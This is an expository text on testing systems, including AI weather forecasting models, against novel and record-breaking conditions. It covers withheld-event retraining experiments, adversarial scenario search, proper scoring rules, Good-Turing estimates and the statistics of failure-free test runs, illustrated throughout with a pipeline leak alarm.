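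They also compared the program's task performance with that of a good ordinary program that could not adapt. One measure divides the tested program's performance after the change by the ordinary program's performance before it. Another divides the tested program's performance after the change by the sum of both programs' performance after it. Suppose the ordinary program wins 60% of games before the change and 20% afterwards, while the tested program wins 45% afterwards. The results are 45/60 = 0.75 and 45/(45 + 20) = 0.69. The second measure can be high even when both programs perform badly, since win rates of 4.5% and 2% would also give 0.69.

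A program can perform well after a change it has not detected. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports independent evaluators' tests of a Monopoly-playing program in trials of 100 games. The program won 76.5% of games with no novelty. On one set of novelties, its detection rate was only 32%, yet it won 81.6% of games. On another, its detection rate was 48%, but it won 28.9%. Holder and colleagues also concluded from the research programme as a whole that performance after a change does not depend directly on detecting it. Detection may matter more for a leak alarm, because a controller who knows that something is different can take over.

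Having independent authors write the tests doesn't entirely remove the problem. By the end of SAIL-ON, every program had to handle all eight types of novelty, so its designers could prepare for the types even though the examples were secret. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that the secrecy made results hard for outside reviewers to verify. They also found no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance. Independent authors can also include only the novelties they can imagine, which may be why DARPA preferred generators with unpredictable output to long lists of prepared situations.

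### Generating scenarios by computer

The simplest way to generate a test condition is to alter a real case. The engineers could take one of the 35 recorded leaks and add noise to the readings, delay some of them or remove a gauge. This preserves much of the original's realism, but the edited readings may be physically impossible. For example, someone might simulate a larger leak by changing only the pressure, when a real one would also change the flow.

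A simulator calculates all the readings from a model of the pipe, so they at least agree with one another, and it can simulate a leak at 75 bar without spilling any oil. The engineers still have to decide which runs to try. Most randomly chosen runs would resemble ordinary operation, so they can instead use a directed search for the smallest change that produces a failure.

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a search of this kind to turn ordinary hurricanes into extreme ones. A gray swan is a plausible extreme event that has not yet happened. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in September 2022 and came ashore in Nova Scotia. They aimed to produce a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned sharply west in 2012 and struck the East Coast of the United States.

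They fed the weather of 22 September into a forecasting model, ran it forward 48 hours, and scored the result with a loss, a number that the search tries to make as small as possible. In simplified notation,

loss = (h − g)² + a × C + b × R.

Here h is the forecast height of an atmospheric pressure level near where Sandy came ashore. This height falls as a storm there gets stronger, and g is a very low target for h. C is the average squared change to the starting temperatures, so the term a × C favours small changes. R measures how abruptly the simulated atmosphere changes in its first hour. Without the term b × R, the search would fill the starting conditions with noise that quickly dies away.

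The model is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a tiny change to each starting value would affect the loss. The search uses this to perform gradient descent. It adjusts all the values slightly to reduce the loss, runs the forecast again, and repeats these steps 1,000 times.

In the unaltered forecast, the storm ended up near Nova Scotia with a central pressure of 976 hPa. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and Sandy's minimum was 940 hPa. The first 100 to 200 rounds of the search moved the storm to the mid-Atlantic coast, and the remaining rounds strengthened it to 919 hPa. With the same settings, the search also turned four other hurricanes into storms stronger than Sandy, with pressures of 922 to 936 hPa.

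Hakim and Agrawal then tested which of the changes mattered. Altering only the hurricane left the forecast close to the original, but altering only the surrounding weather produced a storm of 954 hPa in roughly the right place. The most important changes slightly weakened and shifted a trough, a dip in the jet stream to the west, which then merged with the hurricane. A tester can use a result like this to improve the list of factors, for example by adding the trough's position to a list that had included only the hurricane's strength and position.

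The strength of the storm depends on the settings. The search reached only 940 hPa when the penalty on changes was five times as large, and 896 hPa with no penalty, so 919 hPa is not an absolute worst case. The search also doesn't give a probability. The researchers ran 1,000 forecasts with random temperature changes of the same average size, and none came close to the extreme storm in position or strength. This shows that the search is efficient, but also suggests that the storm is unlikely. At one point the trough cooled to −22 °C, a degree colder than the record for that date and hour at Wallops Island, Virginia, where measurements go back to 1963.

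Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used a different method that does give probabilities. They ran 400 climate simulations in parallel, regularly stopping those that seemed unlikely to lead to a heat wave and duplicating the promising ones. Because they tracked the duplication, they could still calculate how often each kind of heat wave occurs in the simulator. Their estimates agreed with those from 50,000 ordinary runs.

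The results depended heavily on how the method chose which runs to duplicate. Lancelin and colleagues chose them using an AI weather forecast. When they used the current temperature instead, as earlier researchers had, the estimates levelled off at about the strength of a once-in-a-century heat wave, which falsely suggested that nothing hotter was possible. A search may therefore find no failure because it covered the wrong conditions.

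For the leak alarm, a search could start from a simulated copy of a recorded leak at 55 bar and look for the smallest change in pressure, temperature or pump speed that keeps the alarm silent. If an extra 2 bar is enough, the engineers have found a weakness close to everyday operating conditions. If it takes an extra 40 bar, the failure is outside the operating conditions, and the company only needs to make sure that the alarm displays "not covered" there.

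### Changes before a run and during it

A tester can set a condition before a run or introduce it partway through, and the results may be quite different. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a benchmark for programs that control a simulated robot arm in tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. It has 22 kinds of change that the tester fixes before a run and 20 that occur during it, such as an object moving or something blocking the camera. Across 17 programs, success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5% on the unaltered tasks, from 33.9% to 71.2% with changes in place from the start, and from 35.3% to 81.8% with changes during the run.

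Changes that are present from the start are sometimes harder to handle than changes that happen during a run, and sometimes easier. One program, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the place where it had to put the object was different from the start, but in only 29.2% when that place changed during the run. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% of runs when the change was present from the start and 60.8% when it came later. The company should therefore test both a gauge that reads 2 bar too low all year and one whose reading drops by 2 bar in the middle of an hour, which might look much more like a leak.

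Combining changes reduced success the most. Five of the programs succeeded in 69.6% to 99.2% of runs with either of two changes alone, but in 9.2% to 12.9% with both. A program called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 12.5% of runs with both changes, compared with the roughly 66% (0.696 × 0.942) expected if the two changes caused failures independently.

This may be a real weakness, or the combined change may have made seven of the eight test tasks impossible. Either could explain why all five programs scored close to one in eight. The researchers put the benchmark through six rounds of human review, but these covered the 1,648 tasks with a single change. The result of one change to how the arm carries out its movements is easier to interpret. With that change, 15 of the 17 programs had a success rate of 5% or less, but the other two succeeded in 71.7% and 86.7% of runs, so the task was still possible.

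### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator contains only what its developers put in. If the company's simulator assumes that the pipe holds only oil, it will never produce a theft in which water replaces the oil, no matter how many times the engineers run it. Hakim and Agrawal's forecasting model had a similar gap because its grid was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. Its unaltered forecast put Fiona's pressure at 976 hPa when the actual pressure was about 930 to 935 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal acknowledge that the surrounding weather may have seemed so important mainly because the model couldn't represent the hurricane properly.

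The researchers checked the extreme storm by running the same starting conditions on two finer versions of the model. The storm appeared in nearly the same place in both, with pressures of 927 and 929 hPa. This is reassuring, but the versions share the same basic design, and the researchers still want to test the result in a traditional weather model with a finer grid. Lancelin and colleagues also validated their method against a simulator, and did not settle how well its rare heat waves match real ones.

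Checking whether output looks realistic does little to catch such errors. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) started an AI weather model from completely random numbers, and within a few steps it produced smooth, coherent forecasts.

When the alarm misses a simulated leak, the engineers have to find out whether the alarm or the simulator is at fault. They can check whether the simulator reproduces the recorded leaks and pump restarts that most resemble the failed test, and run the same conditions in a simulator written by someone else. Sometimes they can create the conditions on the real pipeline, for example by draining a measured amount of oil through a valve. They need to check the simulated leaks that the alarm catches just as carefully, because these may be easier to catch than real ones.

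### Estimating what is missing

Engineers can use the Good-Turing estimate to judge roughly how much their list of test conditions leaves out. It divides the number of kinds of case seen exactly once by the total number of cases seen. The result estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next case belongs to a kind not yet observed.

Suppose investigators have assigned a cause to each of the company's 35 leaks, and 7 of the leaks had a cause that appears only once. Then an estimated 7/35, or about 20%, of future leaks will have a cause not in the record. Of the eight or nine leaks expected on the third pipeline in ten years, one or two would have a new cause.

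The reasoning resembles the test in which the engineers held out each leak in turn. The cause of a held-out leak is missing from the other 34 only if no other leak shares it. This is true of 7 of the 35 leaks, so a leak chosen at random from the record has a 20% chance of having a cause that none of the others share.

To derive the estimate more formally, let p_j be the probability that a leak has cause j, and suppose that n leaks occur independently. The chance that none of them has cause j is (1 − p_j)^n. The expected missing mass after n leaks is therefore

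Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^n,

where the sum runs over all causes, including those nobody has seen. The chance that cause j appears exactly once is n p_j (1 − p_j)^(n−1), since any of the n leaks could be the one that has it. Adding this up over all causes gives the expected number of causes seen once, and dividing by n gives

Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^(n−1).

This is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 leaks. The company's estimate is therefore correct on average for a record of 34 leaks. For 35, it is too high on average, by at most about one percentage point. The engineers don't need to know how many causes exist or how likely each one is.

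A single estimate from 35 leaks can still be far from the true value. It also depends on how investigators classify causes. If two of the seven unique causes turn out to be the same, five remain and the estimate falls to 14%. The estimate rises to 100% if investigators describe each leak in so much detail that all 35 causes are unique, and falls to zero if they write "the metal failed" every time. A sensible rule for testing the alarm is to group causes that affect the readings in the same way.

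The derivation assumes that leaks occur independently and that future leaks come from the same source as past ones. One bad batch of pipe could violate the first assumption by causing six leaks in a year, which would enlarge the record without revealing much about other causes. Moving to the third pipeline could violate the second assumption. If that line crosses a harbour and the old ones didn't, anchor strikes could not have appeared in the record, and the 20% figure doesn't account for them. Thieves can also violate the second assumption, because those who know which methods the company can detect will choose a new one.

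The alarm might still detect a leak with a new cause, but the 20% limits what the company can conclude from successful tests on known causes. The engineers can check the estimate against their own history. Suppose the first ten years produced 17 leaks, three of which had a cause seen only once. The estimate at that point would have been 3/17, or 18%, which implies that about three of the next 18 leaks would have new causes. If eight did, the causes of leaks were probably already changing on the old pipelines, and the engineers should expect the 20% to be too low for the third pipeline.

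## Using withheld and record-breaking events as stand-ins for the unforeseen

Engineers can't test a leak alarm on a kind of event that nobody has thought of, but they can test it on known events that its model has never seen. In a withheld-event test, they remove a whole class of known events from the training data, retrain the model, and test it on those events. Because the events are new to the model, its response gives some idea of how it would handle an event that nobody anticipated.

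The company's engineers have already held out each of their 35 leaks in turn, but that was easier than a withheld-event test. Suppose eight of the leaks came from worn valve seals, and the alarm caught seven of them. Whenever the engineers held out one seal leak, the training data still contained the other seven. A withheld-event test removes all eight from the training data at once.

### How to run the test

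The engineers should start by writing down which leaks count as seal leaks and what result would count as a failure. If they wait until they see the results, they may be tempted to reclassify the leaks that the alarm missed, for example by deciding that a cracked valve housing isn't a seal problem. With only eight leaks, dropping two missed ones would raise the sensitivity from 3/8 (38%) to 3/6 (50%).

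They then remove the eight leaks and anything else in the records that could teach the model about them, such as duplicate recordings from a backup gauge or simulated leaks made by altering a real seal leak. The hours just before each leak can make the test unfairly hard. If oil was already seeping out but those hours are labelled "no leak", the model would learn that the early signs of a seal leak are harmless. The engineers also have to redo, without the seal leaks, any choice they used those leaks to make, such as where to set the alarm threshold.

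Next, they train the model from new random starting values, because the existing model may retain what it learned from the seal leaks even if further training excludes them. They train several versions with different seeds to see how much of the result is due to chance.

The test also needs a control. Removing the seal leaks leaves only 27 leaks for training, and a model may do worse simply because it has fewer examples. For each seal leak, the engineers can therefore train a control model that leaves out that leak and seven leaks of other kinds. The control also learns from 27 leaks, but seven of them are seal leaks. Removing eight ordinary hours would be useless as a control because the company has 350,000 of them.

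Finally, the engineers set every version's threshold so that it raises a false alarm in 1% of leak-free hours, and run all the versions on the eight seal leaks. If the control versions catch seven and the versions trained without seal leaks catch three, the alarm depends on having examples of each kind of leak, and its 91% sensitivity is a poor guide to how well it would detect kinds missing from the records. If both catch seven, the model can apply what it learned from other leaks to seal leaks. It might still miss a theft that the thieves hide by pumping in water, which resembles the recorded leaks much less. The people who chose the sensors also knew about seal leaks, and retraining the model does not remove that advantage.

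As with the original 32 leaks in 35, these results come from models other than the one the company will install.

### Choosing what to withhold

The engineers can divide the records in several ways, and each way tests for a different sort of novelty.

| Withhold by | On the pipelines | What the test checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Train on the first ten years (17 leaks), test on the next ten (18 leaks) | Whether the alarm copes with gradual changes | Anything that stayed the same for twenty years |
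| Place | Train on one pipeline, test on the other | Whether the alarm works on an unfamiliar line | Features that only the third pipeline has |
| Kind | Remove all eight seal leaks | Whether lessons from other leaks carry over | Leaks that resemble none on record |
| Severity | Remove the five largest leaks | Whether the alarm can extrapolate from small leaks to large ones | Leaks of ordinary size with a new cause |

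Withholding by time is the closest to real use, since a model is trained on past data and used on future data. But all 18 later leaks might resemble earlier ones. Withholding by kind or severity ensures that the test events differ from the training events in at least one known respect. The engineers can also combine the methods, for instance by training on small leaks from the first ten years and testing on large leaks from the next ten.

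### Hurricanes stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasters have applied these methods on a much larger scale. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had learned only from weaker hurricanes could forecast the strongest ones. Their model, FourCastNet, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state, then repeats this step to forecast several days ahead. They trained it on data from 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model.

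The researchers measured a storm's strength by its central pressure (lower is stronger). They prepared five training sets and trained five versions of FourCastNet on each, with different random starting values.

| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | 25% of the data at random, keeping every Category 3 to 5 storm | About as good as with the full set |
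| No strong storms | All moments with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, roughly Category 3 and above (also 25%) | Much too weak |
| No strong Pacific storms | The same, but only for the Western Pacific | In between |
| No strong Atlantic storms | The same, but only for the North Atlantic | In between |

They also had to remove data from just before each strong storm. FourCastNet learns to predict two six-hour steps ahead in its last stage of training, so keeping a record from six or twelve hours before a storm would have trained the model to predict the storm itself.

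The test covered 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Every version forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting conditions, giving 255 forecasts per storm for each training set. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 mph within 24 hours in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the full and random-removal versions reached Category 5, though about a day late. The versions trained without strong storms always predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, with pressure staying above 980 hPa throughout the five-day forecast. A warning service relying on them would have expected a Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

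The same pattern held across the 20 storms. When a forecast began before the storm became strong, the versions trained without strong storms predicted some strengthening for about a day, then very little once the pressure approached 988 hPa. When a forecast began with a strong storm, they predicted that it would weaken towards the range in their training data. None of their forecasts reached the lowest pressures observed. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

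The random-removal versions rule out the size of the training set as the cause. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because all three groups did about equally well on global weather and on Category 1 and 2 storms. The versions trained without strong storms also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the full versions.

Removing strong storms in only one ocean from the training data had a much smaller effect. The versions trained without strong Pacific storms predicted that every tested Pacific storm would strengthen, and for three of the 13 they did about as well as the full versions. The versions trained without strong Atlantic storms did far better in the Atlantic than those trained without any strong storms. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned in one ocean to another, even though its inputs contain clues about location. Sun and colleagues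 suggest that the remaining gap may come from having fewer strong storms in the training data.

Training on storms with low pressure was not enough for this transfer. The training set with no strong tropical storms still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while hurricanes get theirs from heat released as water vapour condenses. The relationship between wind and pressure also differs between the two types. For the leak alarm, this suggests that records of large leaks from another company's oil pipeline might help it detect a large leak, while records of large pressure drops from pump failures might not.

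The experiment covered one model and one type of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues speculate that other AI weather models have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way. They also note that some other extremes, unlike hurricanes, may be learnable from weaker examples.

### When the model is already trained

This experiment was possible because the researchers had all the training data and the resources to train every version of FourCastNet from random starting values. They could not adapt an existing copy. Each version took about seven days on four graphics processors, so the 25 versions used about 700 processor-days. Newer weather models take much more computing power to train.

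If the company had built its alarm on a large pretrained model from an outside supplier, its engineers usually couldn't run such a test, because they couldn't search the supplier's data for seal leaks, let alone remove them and pay to retrain the model. The model might also have learned about seal leaks indirectly, from accident reports or engineering manuals. Removing the eight leaks from the company's own records would then test only the last stage of training.

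The engineers could ask the supplier to run the test, or they could use leaks that happened after the supplier stopped collecting data. For the second option, they need the date of the most recent data used at any stage of training. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) tests the AI weather model GraphCast on data from January 2022 onward because the developers had fine-tuned that version on data up to the end of 2021.

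### Record rain in Dubai and Texas

In 2024 a storm brought Dubai about twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data of two AI weather models, GraphCast and AIFS. Both still forecast it up to eight days ahead, according to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). The review describes a study that attributes this success to similar weather in other regions of the training data, which fits the transfer between oceans that Sun and colleagues found. But this is a single event, and the forecasts alone can't confirm the explanation. A stronger test would remove similar storms in other regions from the training data, retrain the models and check whether they still forecast the Dubai storm.

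In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) did withhold extreme rainstorms, with more encouraging results. Their model, StormGen, takes the first hours of a storm and generates many ways the rest could unfold. They developed it on ten years of hourly rainfall maps from southeast Texas, which contained 389 rainy episodes. Before generating anything, they set a boundary separating the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall from the rest. They removed all 96 storm windows (stretches of the record) beyond that boundary from training, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017.

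StormGen generated 32 versions of each withheld storm. For a typical storm, 34.4% of the versions were within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak. This share did not fall systematically as the storms became more severe. For Harvey, the model received a single hour of rain and generated 64 continuations, which lasted between 32 and 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the available record. Over two watersheds in Houston, the median continuation produced 268 mm of rain in 24 hours, against 168 mm in the reference data.

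StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet, so these results are consistent with FourCastNet's failure. The researchers told StormGen to generate an extreme storm, though not how long or intense the real one was. A forecaster or a leak alarm has to work out from the data whether something extreme is coming. Tsao and colleagues also acknowledge that StormGen tends to make storms too long and too wet. All 96 withheld windows were extreme, so this tendency may have helped it in the test, and the test could not show how often it would generate extreme rain in place of an ordinary shower.

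### A dispute over record-breaking weather

Testers who can't retrain a model can look for real events more extreme than anything in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, did this for all land except Antarctica. They divided it into 244,450 grid cells and found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in each cell for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, heat records were broken 162,751 times, cold records 32,991 times and wind records 53,345 times.

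The researchers compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all weather in 2020, all three AI models predicted wind better than HRES at nearly all forecast lengths, and GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better at most of them. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than all three at almost every forecast length. The results for 2018 were similar.

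The AI models tended to predict temperatures that were too low during heat records and too high during cold records. These errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES showed much less of this bias. The AI models also predicted too few records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had a soft upper limit near the most extreme values in their training data.

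These records come from far fewer separate weather events, because a single heat wave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells and on several days. Keeping only the largest record in each cell and month did not change the ranking. The researchers also tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had fine-tuned on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year. HRES still did better, even though this should have helped GraphCast.

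Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that much of this difference comes from the comparison itself. The three AI models and HRES each give a single temperature for a given place and time, but HRES's figure comes from one way the weather could develop. The AI models give an average over all the ways it could develop, because they learned to minimise squared error.

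### Why a score on extremes alone can mislead

To see why an average looks muted, suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 30 °C or 40 °C, with equal probability. If a model predicts x, its expected squared error is

½(30 − x)² + ½(40 − x)² = (x − 35)² + 25.

The expected squared error is smallest at x = 35, so a model trained to minimize it should predict 35 °C. If the record is 38 °C, the model will not predict a record, even if it has learned that a record has a 50% chance. Whenever the outcome is uncertain, such a model's prediction will be less extreme than the most extreme possibility, because it averages over all of them.

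Judging forecasts only on days when a record occurred rewards exaggeration. Suppose temperatures, measured in standard deviations above the usual value for the place and month, follow a normal distribution. A single run of a weather model varies as much as the real weather and has a correlation of 0.8 with it. The forecast with the smallest squared error is then 0.8 times the run. A forecaster who exaggerates instead multiplies the run by 1.25.

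| Forecast | Mean squared error on all days | Average forecast when the real value is 3 | Mean squared error on those days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × run | 0.36 | 1.92 | 1.40 |
| Run itself | 0.40 | 2.40 | 0.72 |
| 1.25 × run | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.56 |

All three forecasts contain the same information, since multiplying can turn any one into another. Yet their ranking on extreme days is the reverse of their ranking on all days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Forecasters who know that people will judge them only after disasters have a reason to predict disasters more often than they expect them.

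The example is also relevant to the soft limit that Zhang and colleagues describe. The average forecast is too low by 0.72 when the real value is 2, by 1.08 when it is 3, and by 1.44 when it is 4. So even a forecast with no upper limit can have an error that grows with the margin.

The leak alarm has a simpler version of the same problem, because an alarm that sounds every hour would catch all eight withheld seal leaks. The engineers should therefore set each version's false alarm rate to 1% before comparing them, and include leak-free hours from similar conditions in the test.

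### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Forecasters can avoid the dilemma by stating probabilities and using a proper score, which has its best expected value when they state the true probabilities. The Brier score is a simple example. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, and lower is better. When the true probability is q, the expected score is

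q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the expected score is lowest when p equals q. Suppose certain readings on the pipeline are followed by a leak 10% of the time. An alarm that reports 10% has an expected score of 0.09, and one that reports 90% has an expected score of 0.73. The score is proper only if it includes the cases without a leak. If the company counted only the cases that ended in a leak, the scores would be 0.81 and 0.01, and the alarm that reports 90% would look far better.

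For a quantity such as temperature, forecasters can add up Brier scores over every possible threshold. This gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. To concentrate on extremes, they can count only thresholds above a fixed value t, such as the previous record:

∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz, for all z above t.

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, y is the actual temperature, and 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. On a day without a record, the score still penalises a forecast that assigned a high probability to a record. The score therefore emphasises extremes without selecting days by their outcome.

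### Who forecasts records better

Wessel and colleagues applied such scores to forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They tested two of Google's AI models, GenCast and FGN, which each produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts used to calculate probabilities. They compared these with the European centre's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts. For heat records three days ahead, FGN's Brier score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better.

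Heat records were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble 39–45% of the time with the physics-based ensemble, 11–21% with GenCast and 9–17% with FGN, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. The AI ensembles were slightly larger, at 56 and 64 forecasts, which gives them a small advantage.

This count includes only records that happened, so a model can also do well on it by overpredicting records. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, its share of missed records fell to 9–16%, about the same as FGN's. But three days ahead, only 72% as many records occurred as the corrected ensemble forecast. For FGN the figure was about 97%, so its low share of misses was not due to overpredicting. Without the correction, the physics-based ensemble predicted too few records, and 1.48 times as many occurred as it forecast.

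The ranking also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the starting conditions of HRES, which contained 795,818 heat records in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. The AI models' advantage became inconsistent when measured against ERA5, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The AI models again did better when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, by 10% for FGN and 7% for GenCast three days ahead. The station results are the most convincing because neither AI model learned directly from these measurements, but the advantage is smaller than in the headline figures.

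The new results don't fully explain away the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and ran several checks. In one, they raised or lowered all the forecasts by various amounts and measured the sensitivity and positive predictive value for records at each setting. Raising a muted forecast makes it predict more records, so muting alone should not make a model much worse on this test. HRES still did better than the AI models for heat, cold and wind.

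Another check used only cases in which both HRES and the fine-tuned GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. This removes the advantage of exaggerating, because a predicted record that never happened stays in the set and counts as an error. HRES was again more accurate. This answers part of the objection, but the set of cases was much smaller and left out every record that GraphCast failed to predict. Requiring both models to predict a record may also have favoured HRES, because when two partly independent forecasts agree on a record, the real temperature is likely to be higher than a cautious average from one of them would suggest.

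Wessel and colleagues offer HRES as evidence for their explanation. On more than 80% of records, it forecast higher temperatures than the average of the physics-based ensemble and had a much smaller error. They attribute this to averaging, which makes the ensemble's average less extreme than a single run. But if HRES differed from the ensemble's members only by chance, its forecast should be above their average only about half the time, even on record days. HRES ran on a finer grid than the ensemble in 2022, which may account for some of the difference. Wessel and colleagues also cite two recent studies that statistically corrected single-valued AI forecasts and found more information about extremes in them than in physics-based ones. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) proposes another score for such comparisons.

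The two sets of results can both be right. The older AI models may have been worse than HRES at forecasting records, for reasons that go beyond averaging, while newer probabilistic ones are better than the physics-based ensemble for heat. Wessel and colleagues tested only one variable in one year, so Zhang and colleagues' results for cold and wind remain unchallenged. Wessel and colleagues also say that their results don't rule out a problem with extrapolation. A model may forecast records less accurately than ordinary days and still do better than its competitor.

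### Better tracks, weaker winds

Hurricanes are a harder test for the newer models than heat, because the strongest winds cover a small area and change quickly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, evaluated three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and from 2025. They chose these years so that the storms came after the period covered by each model's training data.

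For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 with enough usable forecasts, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the physics-based ensemble did. GenCast did so for 78%. Both also located the areas of strong wind more accurately. But both underestimated the strongest winds in forecasts up to several days ahead, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. Both were first trained on ERA5, which also underestimates hurricane winds, and further training on better data did not remove the bias. The bias may therefore come partly from the training data rather than from an inability to extrapolate.

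An average score can hide such a difference. FGN had a better CRPS around the storms than the physics-based ensemble, even though its peak winds were less accurate. The company's engineers could have the same problem if they combined leak detection, location and size into one score. An alarm that locates leaks well but underestimates large ones might get a good score and still lead a controller to keep pumping.

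Chalumeau and colleagues included only storms that occurred and reached hurricane strength, so their study can't show how often the models predict hurricanes that never form. They also didn't select storms stronger than those in the training data. The experiment by Sun and colleagues is more informative about how models handle such storms, although it used an older model that gives a single forecast.

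### Records that are ordinary elsewhere

Zhang et al. and Wessel et al. both define records separately for each place and month. In July 2022, London was hotter than in any July from 1979 to 2017, but the same temperature is common in Baghdad, and a global model is trained on data from both cities. As *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* points out, an event that is unprecedented in one place may have many precedents in the training data as a whole. Forecasting local records well may therefore be more like FourCastNet's success with storms from another ocean than like successfully forecasting a storm stronger than any in the training data.

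A model trained on similar temperatures elsewhere may still forecast poorly, because the weather that produces them may work differently, just as storms inside the tropics work differently from those outside. Testing how much the newer models rely on such examples would require removing the hottest events everywhere from the training data and retraining the models. Wessel and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind.

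A leak at 75 bar would be a record on the company's own pipelines, but other companies may have operated at that pressure for years. If one of them shares its leak records, the engineers can train one version of the alarm with the high-pressure leaks and one without, then test both on leaks at 75 bar that neither was trained on. If only the version trained on high-pressure leaks catches the test leaks, the alarm can't extrapolate from lower pressures, and the company should also be wary of relying on it in conditions for which nobody has records to share.

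## How much a run of successful tests proves

Suppose the engineers simulate 100 leaks at 75 bar and the alarm catches every one. It could still miss up to 3% of leaks at that pressure, because an alarm with a 3% miss rate would catch 100 in a row about one time in twenty.

### The limit after a run without failures

Let p be the probability of a failure in a single trial. If the trials are independent and p stays the same, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't reject is the upper limit at 95% confidence, and it satisfies

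(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time needed at one trial an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 12 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 342 years |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the engineers need almost 60% more trials to make the same claim. If they fix the fault, they have to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different system. But a team that starts again after every failure without improving anything will eventually get a clean run by luck. If the true failure rate equals the limit that a clean run would support, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one clean run.

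A system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A system that just meets the target, failing once in 10,000 trials on average, has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 585,000.

A run of successful tests also proves less when the tests are not independent. A run of 30,000 consecutive hours contains only three or four winters, so if the alarm fails only in severe cold, the run is closer to four trials than to 30,000.

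### What driving records can show

The best-known use of this calculation concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra (2016) estimated in a commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks.

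Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. The margin of error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of deaths, so an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human driving, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

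Bishop (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that testers should count crashes instead of deaths. Because crashes are much more common, about a million miles would be enough to show that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers. Seat belts and air bags would still stop most crashes from becoming fatal. This assumes that driverless cars have the same mix of minor and severe crashes as human drivers. A car that has few minor crashes but sometimes fails to brake at high speed would do well on Bishop's measure.

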